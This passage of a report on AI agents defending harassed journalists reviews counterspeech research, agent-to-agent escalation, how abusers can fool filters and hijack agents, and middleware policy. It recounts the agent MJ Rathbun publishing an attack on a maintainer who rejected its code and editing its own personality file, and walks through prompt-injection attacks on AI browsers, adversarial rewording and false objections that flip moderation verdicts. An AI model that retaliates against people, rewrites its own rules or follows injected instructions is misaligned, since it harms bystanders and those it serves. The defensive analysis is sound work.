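Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised the replies as machine-written and felt deceived, because the accounts posed as ordinary users. They didn't ask the recipients, so this is a guess. Rudeness is a less likely explanation, since the researchers checked the tone of every reply before posting it.

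The results also conflict with Hangartner's, in which empathy worked and warnings didn't. Bär and colleagues think X may have become more hostile between the two studies. Whatever the reason, an agent can't rely on a style of reply just because it worked on the same platform three years earlier.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that replies tailored to the conversation can seem better to readers than generic ones. It compared replies that drew on the user's profile, the conversation and the community's norms. It did not measure whether abusers changed their behaviour.

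A field experiment on Reddit shows how much those two things can differ. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people to talk privately with a chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments and Perspective had scored it as toxic. The invitation made clear that they would be talking to a bot, and 893 people agreed to take part. Some were in a control group and had no conversation.

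The first bots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many participants found them condescending. Later bots were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29 to 11 per cent, and the share in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12 to 34 per cent. But neither version significantly reduced toxic posting over the following month. People with the most toxic histories tended to have the most hostile conversations.

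### Writing for the onlookers

Replies may influence other readers more than they influence the abuser. In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, tweets that received an appeal to perspective later got 0.9 likes on average, compared with 2.0 for tweets that received no reply. Deleted tweets can't collect likes, but there were probably too few extra deletions to explain the whole difference. The result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

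Model-written replies may have a similar effect. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 such replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement with tweets that had at least ten views fell by more than 20 per cent. Bär and colleagues didn't measure onlookers' reactions, so their replies might have helped in this way even though they failed to change the senders.

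A bot's reply could also affect whether other people defend the journalist. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 52 people, mostly undergraduates, hateful posts on a simulated discussion site, followed by replies from a clearly labelled bot. The participants opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. They rated the bot 3.3 out of 5 for credibility and 2.8 for the strength of its reasons. Some said a good reply would encourage them to join in, while others felt they no longer needed to speak up because the bot had already replied. If the second reaction is common, an agent that answers every insult could leave the journalist with fewer human defenders.

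The most promising reply is a plainly stated opinion without insults. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and found the least hate and toxicity after people stated opinions this way. The journalist's agent might write, "I stand by this report, and the documents are linked in the article." Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially against organised extremists, but it would be risky for an agent that might mistake a friendly reader for an abuser.

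Even a good reply can draw attention to the abuse. Gennaro and colleagues decided against sending neutral replies to a comparison group, partly because such replies might have made the hateful tweets more visible. The journalist could avoid this by posting her statement on her own page instead of under an abusive post.

### Setting a boundary

None of these experiments tested a direct request from the target to stop. The stock warnings on X come closest, but strangers sent them, and they warned about hate speech in general. A single request might work on an acquaintance who hasn't realised that the messages are unwelcome, and it gives the journalist a record of having asked. It would achieve little against 1,470 strangers, most of whom will never write again.

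A reply to a stalker or former partner could make things worse, because it shows him that the account is active and that he can get a response. As with a police report, the journalist should decide for herself whether to send the request, ideally with advice from someone who knows the case. The agent shouldn't converse with him afterward.

### Wasting the attacker's time

Automated scam-baiting uses an AI that poses as a potential victim and keeps a fraudster talking. In 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a voice bot that plays a rambling grandmother. The method makes sense because fraudsters want money and have limited time. A fraudster who talks to bots for two hours of an eight-hour day has a quarter less time for real victims.

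Many harassers want a reaction, and a reply gives them one. In a pile-on, each person also spends very little time on the attack. If 1,470 people spend 20 seconds each on an insult, the total is about eight hours. An agent that tries to keep them talking would encourage them to spend longer on the journalist.

The closest evidence comes from the Reddit chatbots, which stayed calm when people insulted them or tried to trick them. Foote and colleagues found that people who came to troll soon got bored and gave up. This suggests that calm replies would help an agent end a conversation but not prolong it. The median conversation had only three messages from each side. To hold a troll's attention for an hour, the agent would probably have to seem upset, which is what the troll wants. Since the agent would be pretending to be the journalist, the troll could also publish screenshots of her apparent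 distress.

Scam-baiting might work better on someone who is blackmailing her for money with an intimate picture, because wasting a fraudster's time costs him money. But he could publish the picture when he realises he has been talking to a bot.

### An agent that took a refusal as an attack

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh.

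The post claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. It also accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things he hadn't said. Another AI had apparently made up the quotations, and the site later withdrew the article.

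The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After people criticised the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The agent published an apology, but the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

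The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, and not to be an asshole. One line read, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The rejected code, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, which is one piece of evidence that the agent acted autonomously.

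Someone facing harassment might easily give a protective agent the same instructions. The journalist might reasonably tell her agent, "Don't let anyone bully me," but the agent then has to decide what counts as bullying. MJ Rathbun's post treated an ordinary refusal as discrimination, and the journalist's agent could make the same mistake with a moderator who rejects its report or a source who declines an interview. If it researched that person and published an attack, it would be harassing them on her behalf.

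It isn't clear how often people use AI agents for harassment. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples.

### When both sides use agents

A commenter on Shambaugh's post joked that he should have had a "defender bot" to answer the attack. If he had, two agents could have argued with each other. All the trials described above had a person on one side, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding.

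Speed is the most obvious difference. If each agent answers in ten seconds, the pair produces six messages a minute, or 2,880 while the journalist sleeps for eight hours. By morning, a misunderstanding could have become a long public quarrel under her name.

The agents would also have many chances to misread each other. Suppose both start out polite, but each message has a 5 per cent chance of seeming hostile to its recipient. The chance that neither agent has misread anything after n messages is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below half at the fourteenth message. At six messages a minute, that takes less than two and a half minutes. An agent that misreads a message as hostile then replies sharply, and the other correctly classifies that reply as hostile. From then on, the agents can make the quarrel worse even if they classify every message correctly.

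In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024) studied people's replies to 49,539 newcomers who had used hate speech in 104 Reddit forums. Newcomers who received a reply opposing the hate were 2 percentage points less likely to post in another thread in the same forum. But more toxic replies were more likely to get toxic answers. The researchers matched similar users instead of assigning replies at random, so other differences between the users may explain some of these results.

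Whether a quarrel dies out depends on r, the average number of new hostile messages that each hostile message provokes. When r is below 1, a single hostile message leads to this many in total, including itself:

total = 1 / (1 − r)

If each hostile message draws an average of r hostile replies, one message leads to a total of 2 messages, including the first, when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9. Two agents that always answer hostility with hostility have an r of 1, so the exchange never ends. If supporters' agents join in and raise r to 1.5, the tenth round alone contains about 38 messages.

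People keep r down by getting bored, feeling embarrassed or going to bed. The trolls on Reddit gave up after a few messages, but a troll with an agent could leave it running. A calm agent would help because it doesn't return insults. But calm replies can also provoke people, as the condescending Reddit bots did, and the other side's agent might classify those replies as hostile. The reliable way to end the exchange is for one agent to stop replying.

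### Limits on replies

The simplest limit is for the agent to write only drafts and for the journalist to approve each one before it is posted. This would have stopped MJ Rathbun's post if its operator had read it first. It also lets the journalist put the reply in her own words. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites research in which people hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because these lacked their personal voice and felt inauthentic.

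To approve replies, she has to look at the abuse, and after 50 drafts she may approve the rest without reading them. The agent should offer only a few drafts, and her editor could check them instead. A delay of a few hours may not matter, since Gennaro and colleagues allowed themselves a day to reply and still got some tweets deleted. But approval only catches replies that look wrong. Bär and colleagues checked every model-written reply, and the replies were still ineffective.

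A cap on replies prevents endless quarrels even if the agent misjudges a message. With a limit of one reply to each account, an exchange with another agent ends almost immediately. The abuser then gets the last word, which may feel like a defeat. He could also open new accounts to get more replies, so the agent needs a daily limit as well. But he could then use up the day's replies with trivial insults before posting a damaging lie. The journalist should be able to answer the lie herself even after the agent has reached its limit.

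The agent should also disclose that an AI is writing. If it poses as the journalist and somebody finds out, readers may doubt other things she has written. A label may, however, lead people to take the reply less seriously or try to trick the agent, perhaps into revealing her private details. The evidence doesn't settle this. The undisclosed replies on X didn't work, and the openly labelled bots on Reddit had some thoughtful conversations but didn't change behaviour either. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to send the same replies with and without a label.

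Another limit would keep the agent to the conversation where the abuse appeared, and forbid it to research the sender or publish anything about them elsewhere. This would make it harder for the journalist to expose an organised campaign. But exposing people is reporting, which she should do herself, particularly since she may be held responsible for what the agent publishes.

Finally, the agent's permission to reply should expire. The journalist could let her agent post for an hour while she or her editor is watching, then have it go back to writing drafts. It might then post no replies to an attack that starts overnight, but it could still hide messages, save evidence and wake her if there is a credible threat.

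## How can an abuser manipulate the agent?

A protective agent has to read an abuser's messages, even if the journalist it serves stops reading them, because it has to know what a message contains before it can decide whether to hide, save or report it. Anyone who can write to her can therefore try to manipulate her agent, and can keep trying from new accounts.

An abuser might want to get abuse past the agent, get innocent people blocked or reported, make the agent act against the person it serves, or distort what it learns. He can trick a word list or a classifier only into giving a wrong verdict, but he can trick an AI agent that sends messages and opens web pages into doing much more damage. Researchers have tested classifiers, chatbots and AI browsers for such weaknesses, but there seems to be no published test of an agent defending someone under attack.

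### Getting abuse past the filter

Every filter makes mistakes, and an abuser can search for them. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, altered abusive messages so that people still recognised the abuse more than 86 per cent of the time, while thirteen moderation systems caught less than 1 per cent of it. They needed only three queries to a detector to do this.

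An abuser can use trial and error against the journalist's agent only if he can find out which of his messages got through. Quarantine makes this harder because the agent hides a reply only from the journalist, so the sender sees no difference. He can learn how the agent judged his message from a block or a public answer, and could also learn it from a Bluesky labeller's public labels.

An abuser can also practise attacks on his own copy of a classifier. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked four toxicity classifiers with full access to their internal workings. Small changes of wording reversed the classification of between 33 and 69 per cent of the test posts. Most abusers couldn't carry out such an attack unaided, but anyone can get this access to a classifier that is free to download, such as Detoxify.

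Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that switching off a single component of a classifier corrected its verdict on between 24 and 70 per cent of the posts that had fooled it. But in the classifier where this worked best, the component was also important for judging ordinary posts. Without it, accuracy on a balanced set of unaltered posts fell from 80 to 68 per cent. The benefit also depended on which group a post was about. Switching off two components in another classifier raised accuracy on altered posts by 90 percentage points for those about Hindus, but by only 50 for those about Black people.

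Rules about the sender apply regardless of how a message is worded. If the agent quarantines every message from an account less than a week old, it will catch a disguised insult from a new account, but also the first message from a source who opened an account to contact the journalist safely. The agent could also examine a picture of each message as it appears on her screen, which would bring it closer to what she sees. However, this takes more computing power, and a picture can contain instructions aimed at the agent.

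### Getting innocent people blocked

Some abusers would rather isolate the journalist than reach her. Such an abuser can trick her agent into filing false reports against innocent people. He could file them himself, but when the reports come from her account, those people blame her.

Very small changes can make a classifier label a harmless message as toxic. In one of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's examples, this happened to a complaint about the US immigration system after a trivial change to how it named the country. An abuser can't edit another person's message, though, so he has to make the agent attribute abuse to the wrong person.

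An abuser could open an account with the name and photograph of one of the journalist's sources and send threats from it. An agent that identifies people by display name would block the real source, so it should use the account's permanent ID, which it needs for evidence anyway. The abuser could also send a fake screenshot of a message from the source, so the agent should block or report people only for messages it has retrieved from the platform itself. However, a friend's screenshot may be the only evidence of a threat in a private group. The agent can save the screenshot and alert the journalist, but she should decide whether to believe it.

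### Arguing with the agent

An abuser might also try to persuade the agent that its verdict was wrong. In some moderation systems, a model reconsiders its verdict when a human reviewer objects. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the objection is false.

Each model first labelled a post as hateful or normal. It then read an invented objection in favour of the wrong label and labelled the post again. Some objections only contradicted the model. Others misstated the rule for what counts as hateful, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or did both. The table shows the results on a dataset of social media posts about stereotypes, for the type of objection that most reduced each model's accuracy.

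| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hateful posts judged correctly | Harmless posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 43.7% | 89.3% → 53.8% | 80.2% → 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 22.3% | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 45.1% | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |

Hateful and harmless posts count equally towards these accuracy figures, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Three of the four models ended up below that. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were about equally accurate at first, but a bare contradiction lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by only 3 percentage points and Gemini-2.5's by about 20. A good score on an ordinary test is therefore a poor guide to how easily somebody can talk a model out of a correct answer.

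Most models were more easily led to condemn harmless posts than to excuse hateful ones. GPT-5.1 lost slightly more accuracy on hateful posts in this dataset, but it followed the general pattern on a second dataset with more implicit hate. Its accuracy there fell from 77 to 45 per cent on harmless posts and from 76 to 61 per cent on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B was more inclined to excuse hate. If the journalist's agent is like most of these models, an abuser who can argue with it will find it easier to get one of her readers blocked than to get himself unblocked.

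The models' explanations didn't reliably show how they had reached their verdicts. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to explain its final verdicts. After objections that misstated the rule, about a third of its explanations on the second dataset reinterpreted the post without mentioning any change of verdict, and only 8 per cent mentioned one. The agent's log should therefore record everything the model read before each verdict, as well as the reason it gave.

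Lu and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Adding a comment in favour of the correct label before the false objection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first dataset from 22 to 54 per cent. But accuracy rose because the model called almost every post hateful, and it still misjudged 92 per cent of the harmless ones. Telling the model to disregard the reviewer and judge the post afresh raised accuracy to 44 per cent, with similar results for hateful and harmless posts. The same instruction raised Gemma4-E4B's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

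The models received the false objections as feedback from a reviewer, a role that a stranger replying to the journalist doesn't normally have. The results carry over only to agents that let outsiders argue with them, for example by considering appeals from people they have blocked. The results may also be out of date, since companies have released newer models, including two that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

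An agent can still offer appeals if a person decides them. Suppose it has hidden 360 abusive messages and 30 harmless ones, each from a different sender. If all 30 harmless senders appeal and a tenth of the abusive ones do, the journalist or her editor has 66 appeals to read instead of 390 messages. But harmless senders need to know that the agent hid their messages before they can appeal, and the agent can't tell them without also telling the abusers.

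### Making the agent act against its user

Prompt injection happens when an AI agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. A language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's message as one run of text, and it may fail to tell them apart. An injected instruction could make the journalist's agent do things a classifier can't, such as unblock an abuser, forward her sources' messages or publish her home address.

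In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take control of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit page and clicked a button to have Comet summarise it. One comment on the page contained hidden instructions, and Comet followed them. It looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time password for the user's Perplexity account, read the password in the user's Gmail and posted it with the email address in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account without any further action by the user.

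Perplexity changed Comet, but Brave later found that the changes hadn't fully solved the problem. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet also followed instructions in an image, even when people could barely see the instructions. In Fellou, another AI browser, a malicious page could override the user's request as soon as the user asked Fellou to open it.

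These attacks depend on a user visiting a malicious page. An abuser can reach a protective agent more easily, because the agent has to open every message.

Newer models are much harder to hijack. In August 2025, Willison (2025) reported tests by the AI company Anthropic of a browser agent based on its Claude models. Without added safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks in 123 test cases succeeded. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, in July 2026. According to The Decoder, no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for prompt injection.

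Zero in 129 is an impressive result, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. If one scenario in 43 were vulnerable, testing 129 scenarios would still turn up no vulnerable ones about 5 per cent of the time. The tests also cover only one company's models, and a protective agent that runs on a cheaper model may be easier to hijack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

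Persistence matters too, because people who harass someone often send hundreds of messages. If each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A low success rate for single attempts gives little protection against an abuser who keeps trying. If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 26 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist a similar one. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent,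 the rate would have reached that level after eight. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt.

### Corrupting what the agent learns

A hijacked agent might do its damage in a minute, but a mistrained one could keep making mistakes for months. There seems to be no published study of abusers deliberately corrupting a personal filter, but we can infer the likely weak points from how these filters learn.

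An abuser could exploit the way PRISM adjusts its thresholds. He could send the journalist many messages that score fairly low but are unpleasant enough for her to hide. Each time she hid one, her honest correction would make the filter stricter, until it began hiding her friends' messages.

The system in *Case as Judge* has a different weakness. It decides by a vote of similar past cases, so if it also stored its own verdicts, its mistakes would count as votes. Suppose the journalist has marked three versions of an insult as abusive, but the agent has wrongly passed four similar messages. The next version would get through by four votes to three.

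An agent that writes notes for itself is even more exposed, because an injected instruction could end up in the notes and influence it every day. The agent MJ Rathbun, for instance, could edit its own personality file.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who sent models a neutral request to reconsider after they had read one false objection. The request didn't restore the models' original accuracy, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by another 9 to 14 per cent. A second false objection of a different kind reduced accuracy further, by 18 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 30 per cent for Qwen3-8B. These results suggest that asking an agent to reconsider is a poor way to repair it, but they don't show that a false argument would still influence it the next day, because the effects occurred within a single conversation.

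### Abusers who pose as victims

An abuser can also use a protective tool by pretending to need its help. In October, Mehrotra (2026) warned in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. The article appears to be based on *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), which tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for victims of abuse by a partner, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

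The researchers selected 193 questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora. Of these, 54 seemed to come from people who might want to abuse a partner, such as someone asking which spyware works on a recent iPhone. The researchers gave the general models every question with a statement that the person asking was a victim. For Ruth and Aimee, they added that the person was safe. For Ruth, they also added that the questions were about the person's own devices.

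All four chatbots could assist perpetrators, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the potentially abusive questions. That may mean four out of six, because the researchers put all 193 questions to Ruth and Aimee but rated their answers to only 49, of which six were potentially abusive. The general models are also old now. The study shows that these safeguards can fail, but it's a poor guide to how often current chatbots would help a stalker.

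Manipulation is hard to prevent because a victim and a stalker can ask the same question. Prakash and colleagues point out that stalkerware and parental-control apps can do similar things and differ mainly in consent and power. A chatbot can't establish either from a typed question. If it refused every question about tracking, it would turn away people who want to know whether a partner is tracking them. The study's sample had 139 apparently genuine questions and 54 suspicious ones, so refusing them all would have turned away more than two apparent victims for each possible abuser.

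The answers to genuine questions weren't good either. Experts found fault with 86 per cent of the 268 they rated. The chatbots sometimes suggested changing passwords to stop harassment on social media, which wouldn't work. They also often failed to warn users not to alert the abuser before collecting evidence, or that cutting off the abuser's access could make the abuse worse. When 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse rated the answers, they were no more confident about following the ones the experts considered flawless than the others.

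Unlike a public chatbot, a personal agent serves a known person, so it can refuse to answer anyone else, look up other people's locations or monitor their devices. But this doesn't help if an abuser controls the victim's account, because the agent will mistake the abuser for its user.

### Separating the reader from the actor

The most thorough defence against prompt injection is to split the agent into two parts. One part reads strangers' messages but can only fill in a fixed form. The other can hide, save or report messages, but it sees only the form. Suppose the form offers ten labels and two levels of urgency. Even if an abuser hijacks the first part, it can produce only 20 results, and none of them can contain the journalist's address or an order to send an email. The attack can still make the agent misjudge a message, as any filter sometimes does.

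This separation makes the agent less useful. The acting part can't write a reply that answers a specific accusation, because it never receives the accusation. It also can't react to the mention of the journalist's train unless the form includes an item such as "knows her movements". A free-text summary would solve both problems, but the reading part could copy an injected instruction into it.

A looser approach gives one model both kinds of text but marks which parts come from strangers. Chaikin and Sahib recommend this for browsers, but warn that the model's output may still be unsafe. They suggest independently checking each proposed action against the user's request. But if the checker is another model that reads the same hostile message, the message might fool both models.

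PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information flow control. In this method, ordinary software outside the model tracks where each piece of information came from and enforces fixed rules about what it may affect. For example, a rule might prevent anything in a stranger's message from determining who receives an email. The rule holds even if the model is fooled, but it would also stop the agent from replying to a genuine source who writes, "Please use my other address."

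### Giving the agent few permissions

The attack on Comet worked because the browser could read the user's account page, open their email and post on Reddit. If it had lacked any one of these abilities, the attack would have failed in the form that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated. In describing its defences, Anthropic explains that browser agents are vulnerable both because any page they open may contain instructions and because they can take many kinds of action.

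An agent that filters replies only needs to read and hide them, so it doesn't need access to the journalist's email, contacts or saved passwords. If the agent uses an API, she may be able to grant it only the necessary permissions. An AI browser can usually access every site she is logged in to, so she should run it in a separate profile logged in only to the social network.

In exchange, she gives up some protection. An agent that can't read her email won't notice that the person threatening her there uses the same phrases as an account on X. She could run a second agent for email and compare the two agents' records herself, but that would take time, and she would have to read the threats.

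### Confirming irreversible steps

Chaikin and Sahib also recommend that a browser ask the user just before it does something sensitive, such as sending an email. A protective agent should likewise ask before it files a report, replies publicly, permanently deletes anything or changes its own permissions. Hiding a message doesn't need approval if the journalist can easily restore it.

The request for approval has to come from ordinary software outside the model. Otherwise a hijacked agent could ask its user to approve a report against her editor by describing it as a report against an abuser. The software should show the exact account, the exact text and where the agent will send it.

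As with drafted replies, she may stop reading the requests if there are too many. Approving reports of 360 messages one at a time, at 15 seconds each, would take her an hour and a half. Combining the messages into 20 reports would cut that to five minutes. Approval also delays everything while she is asleep. Emergency alerts should be exempt if their recipient and wording are fixed in advance. An abuser could then trigger false alarms, but he couldn't use the alert to send her editor a message of his own.

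### Learning only from the user

An agent should change its rules only when its user tells it to. It can store a stranger's message as evidence, but it shouldn't add its own verdict on that message to the cases it learns from, or write anything from the message into its notes. It should also judge each message in a fresh session, so that an argument in one message can't affect its verdict on the next.

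These restrictions make the agent learn more slowly. If abusers invent a new insult, the agent won't pick up its meaning from their conversations, so the journalist will have to read the insult and label it. In a fresh session, the agent also can't see the surrounding thread, which it may need to recognise banter. It could read the thread as untrusted material for that one decision and then discard it, but someone in the thread might still mislead it about that message.

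Because an abuser can choose which messages she corrects, the agent should also limit how fast her corrections take effect. Suppose her threshold for insults is 0.6, and an attack would otherwise push it below 0.45 in one night. If the threshold can move by at most 0.02 a day, it will still be at least 0.58 the next morning. But if she does want a threshold of 0.45, she will have to wait eight days or change the setting by hand. The agent should also keep dated copies of its settings, so that she can restore the ones from the day before an attack began.

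## Should outside filters take over work that platforms do now?

A protective agent adds to the moderation a platform already does. Some supporters of middleware want outside software to take over part of that moderation, mainly because they think a few companies have too much power over public speech. This would affect everyone on a platform, including people who have never been harassed. Most of the evidence comes from shared blocklists and Bluesky's labelling system, and very little from AI agents.

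### The case for middleware

In January 2020, Stanford University convened a working group, led by Francis Fukuyama, to study the power of Google, Facebook, Twitter, Amazon and Apple. The group published the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* that November. Fukuyama told Stanford HAI that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress.

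In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Fukuyama argues that neither governments nor private companies may legitimately suppress lawful speech, however toxic. He also doubts that breaking up Facebook would help. People join the network their friends use, so one of the pieces would probably grow to dominate again. With middleware, posts would stay on the platform, but users would choose among competing outside services to rank, label or filter them.

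This argument applies whoever runs the platforms. Fukuyama was happy when Twitter and Facebook removed Donald Trump in January 2021, but he asked his critics how they would feel if a media tycoon controlled Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022.

Two of those critics, Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, said Fukuyama had dismissed the threat from people who use harassment to keep marginalised groups out of political debate. He replied that policy can't aim to eliminate toxic content, only to stop large platforms from artificially amplifying it or silencing particular voices. That aim doesn't help the journalist much, because a threat sent straight to her does harm without being amplified. So the case for middleware as a check on corporate power is separate from the case for it as a defence against abuse.

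### Filtering is easier than ranking

*Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes moderation from ranking, which selects and orders posts for a feed. A new ranking service for X would have to choose from perhaps 500 million posts a day. A filter only has to read what the platform has already selected for one user, which in the journalist's case is 2,000 replies.

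Hogg and colleagues propose that users subscribe to moderation filters designed by communities or outside companies. Reddit already works a little like this, since its communities add their own rules to the company's. Hogg and colleagues expect large platforms to keep removing illegal, violent and threatening material for everyone.

By 2021, Fukuyama had also settled on a light version of middleware, in which platforms would keep the expensive work of removing pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, and outside services would handle political content. He admitted that the line between political and nonpolitical content is hard to draw. Abuse of journalists is often both, since a campaign of lies about an investigation is political speech as well as a personal attack.

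### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, supports middleware but doubted that it was ready. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), she asked how outsiders would process so much data, how they would get paid, who would pay for moderation, and what would happen to the private posts of users' friends.

Language models have largely solved the processing problem for a filter that serves one person. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens (the word fragments it processes) and each message takes 500 tokens, including the model's instructions. Checking the journalist's 2,000 replies would cost $1, and checking the 100,000 messages she receives in a quiet year, $50. Checking everything posted on X would cost $250,000 a day.

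Open protocols make the larger task more manageable, because a few shared services can index the whole network for many smaller ones. Open protocols also give outsiders the data. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) used 13 days of Bluesky posts, collected with an open-source toolkit and the network's own interfaces. On a closed platform, a filter still needs the company's cooperation or a way to work without it.

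Paying for outside filters is harder than giving them access. An open protocol provides access but no income. Fukuyama's group thought the law would have to make platforms share their advertising revenue with middleware companies. A filter that costs $50 a year to run could charge its users instead, but somebody also has to maintain it and answer complaints. *Last Week in Bluesky* (2025) describes moderation as expensive and hard to fund. It also reports that ROOST, an initiative backed by large technology companies, is building free moderation tools and considering how they could help Bluesky's outside labellers. Free tools would lower a labeller's costs, but it would still need money to pay its moderators.

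Keller's third problem was that moderation takes a lot of human knowledge. Facebook employed tens of thousands of moderators, and no small company could match that. She suggested a shared database where every service could look up, say, a translation of a Brazilian song or the meaning of Kurdish militants' slang, and make its own decision, but nobody had built one. A language model now does part of this job, since it can translate the song and often explain the slang.

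However, Keller worried that such a database would also spread the big platforms' judgements. Language models carry a similar risk, because switching filters may change very little if hundreds of them rely on models from the same three companies.

Outside filters have a discouraging precedent. In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web with lists from organisations they trusted, such as a church or Planned Parenthood. The organisations never produced the lists, because the work was hard, thankless and unpaid.

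Outside moderators did start working on Bluesky, but Hogg and colleagues report that community teams struggled with the number of requests and that some disbanded because of disagreements. A possible reason for the strain is that the labels a target of abuse needs most still depend on people, even in Bluesky's own moderation. Software applied 95 per cent of the company's labels in 2025, mostly to sexual images, but human moderators applied all of the roughly 371,000 labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats (Bluesky, 2026).

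Those labels also arrive slowly. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.6 million of the company's labels and found a median delay of 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". A pile-on would usually be over before the journalist saw a label on the insults. An agent built on a language model could label the insults within seconds, but without careful human review it would make more mistakes.

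Singh and colleagues also checked the labels' accuracy and agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, the service had labelled only 22 per cent of those they considered harmful. The 22 per cent figure is rough. Bluesky labels only about one post in 100, so the random sample probably contained just a few dozen harmful posts, some of them sexual rather than abusive. The outside labellers, which reach only their subscribers, may do better or worse, but nobody seems to have published a similar audit of them.

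The privacy problem has changed least. Keller imagined a cousin who shares breastfeeding pictures with a few friends on Facebook. If one friend's filter can read private posts, the pictures go to a company the cousin never chose. A filter that can't read them may miss content from more than 80 per cent of Facebook users, by Keller's estimate, compared with about 13 per cent of posts on Twitter.

Bluesky largely avoids this problem because its posts are public, but its direct messages aren't. Language models can add to the problem, since a source's message to the journalist might go to the filter's developer and then to the company that runs the model. Running a model on her own computer would keep the message from both companies, but the model would probably be smaller and make more mistakes. Hogg and colleagues describe another option, in which the outside software runs on the platform's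 servers and its developer never sees the messages. Platforms would have to build and pay for that, and they probably won't without a share of the revenue or a legal requirement.

### Lies that everyone else can see

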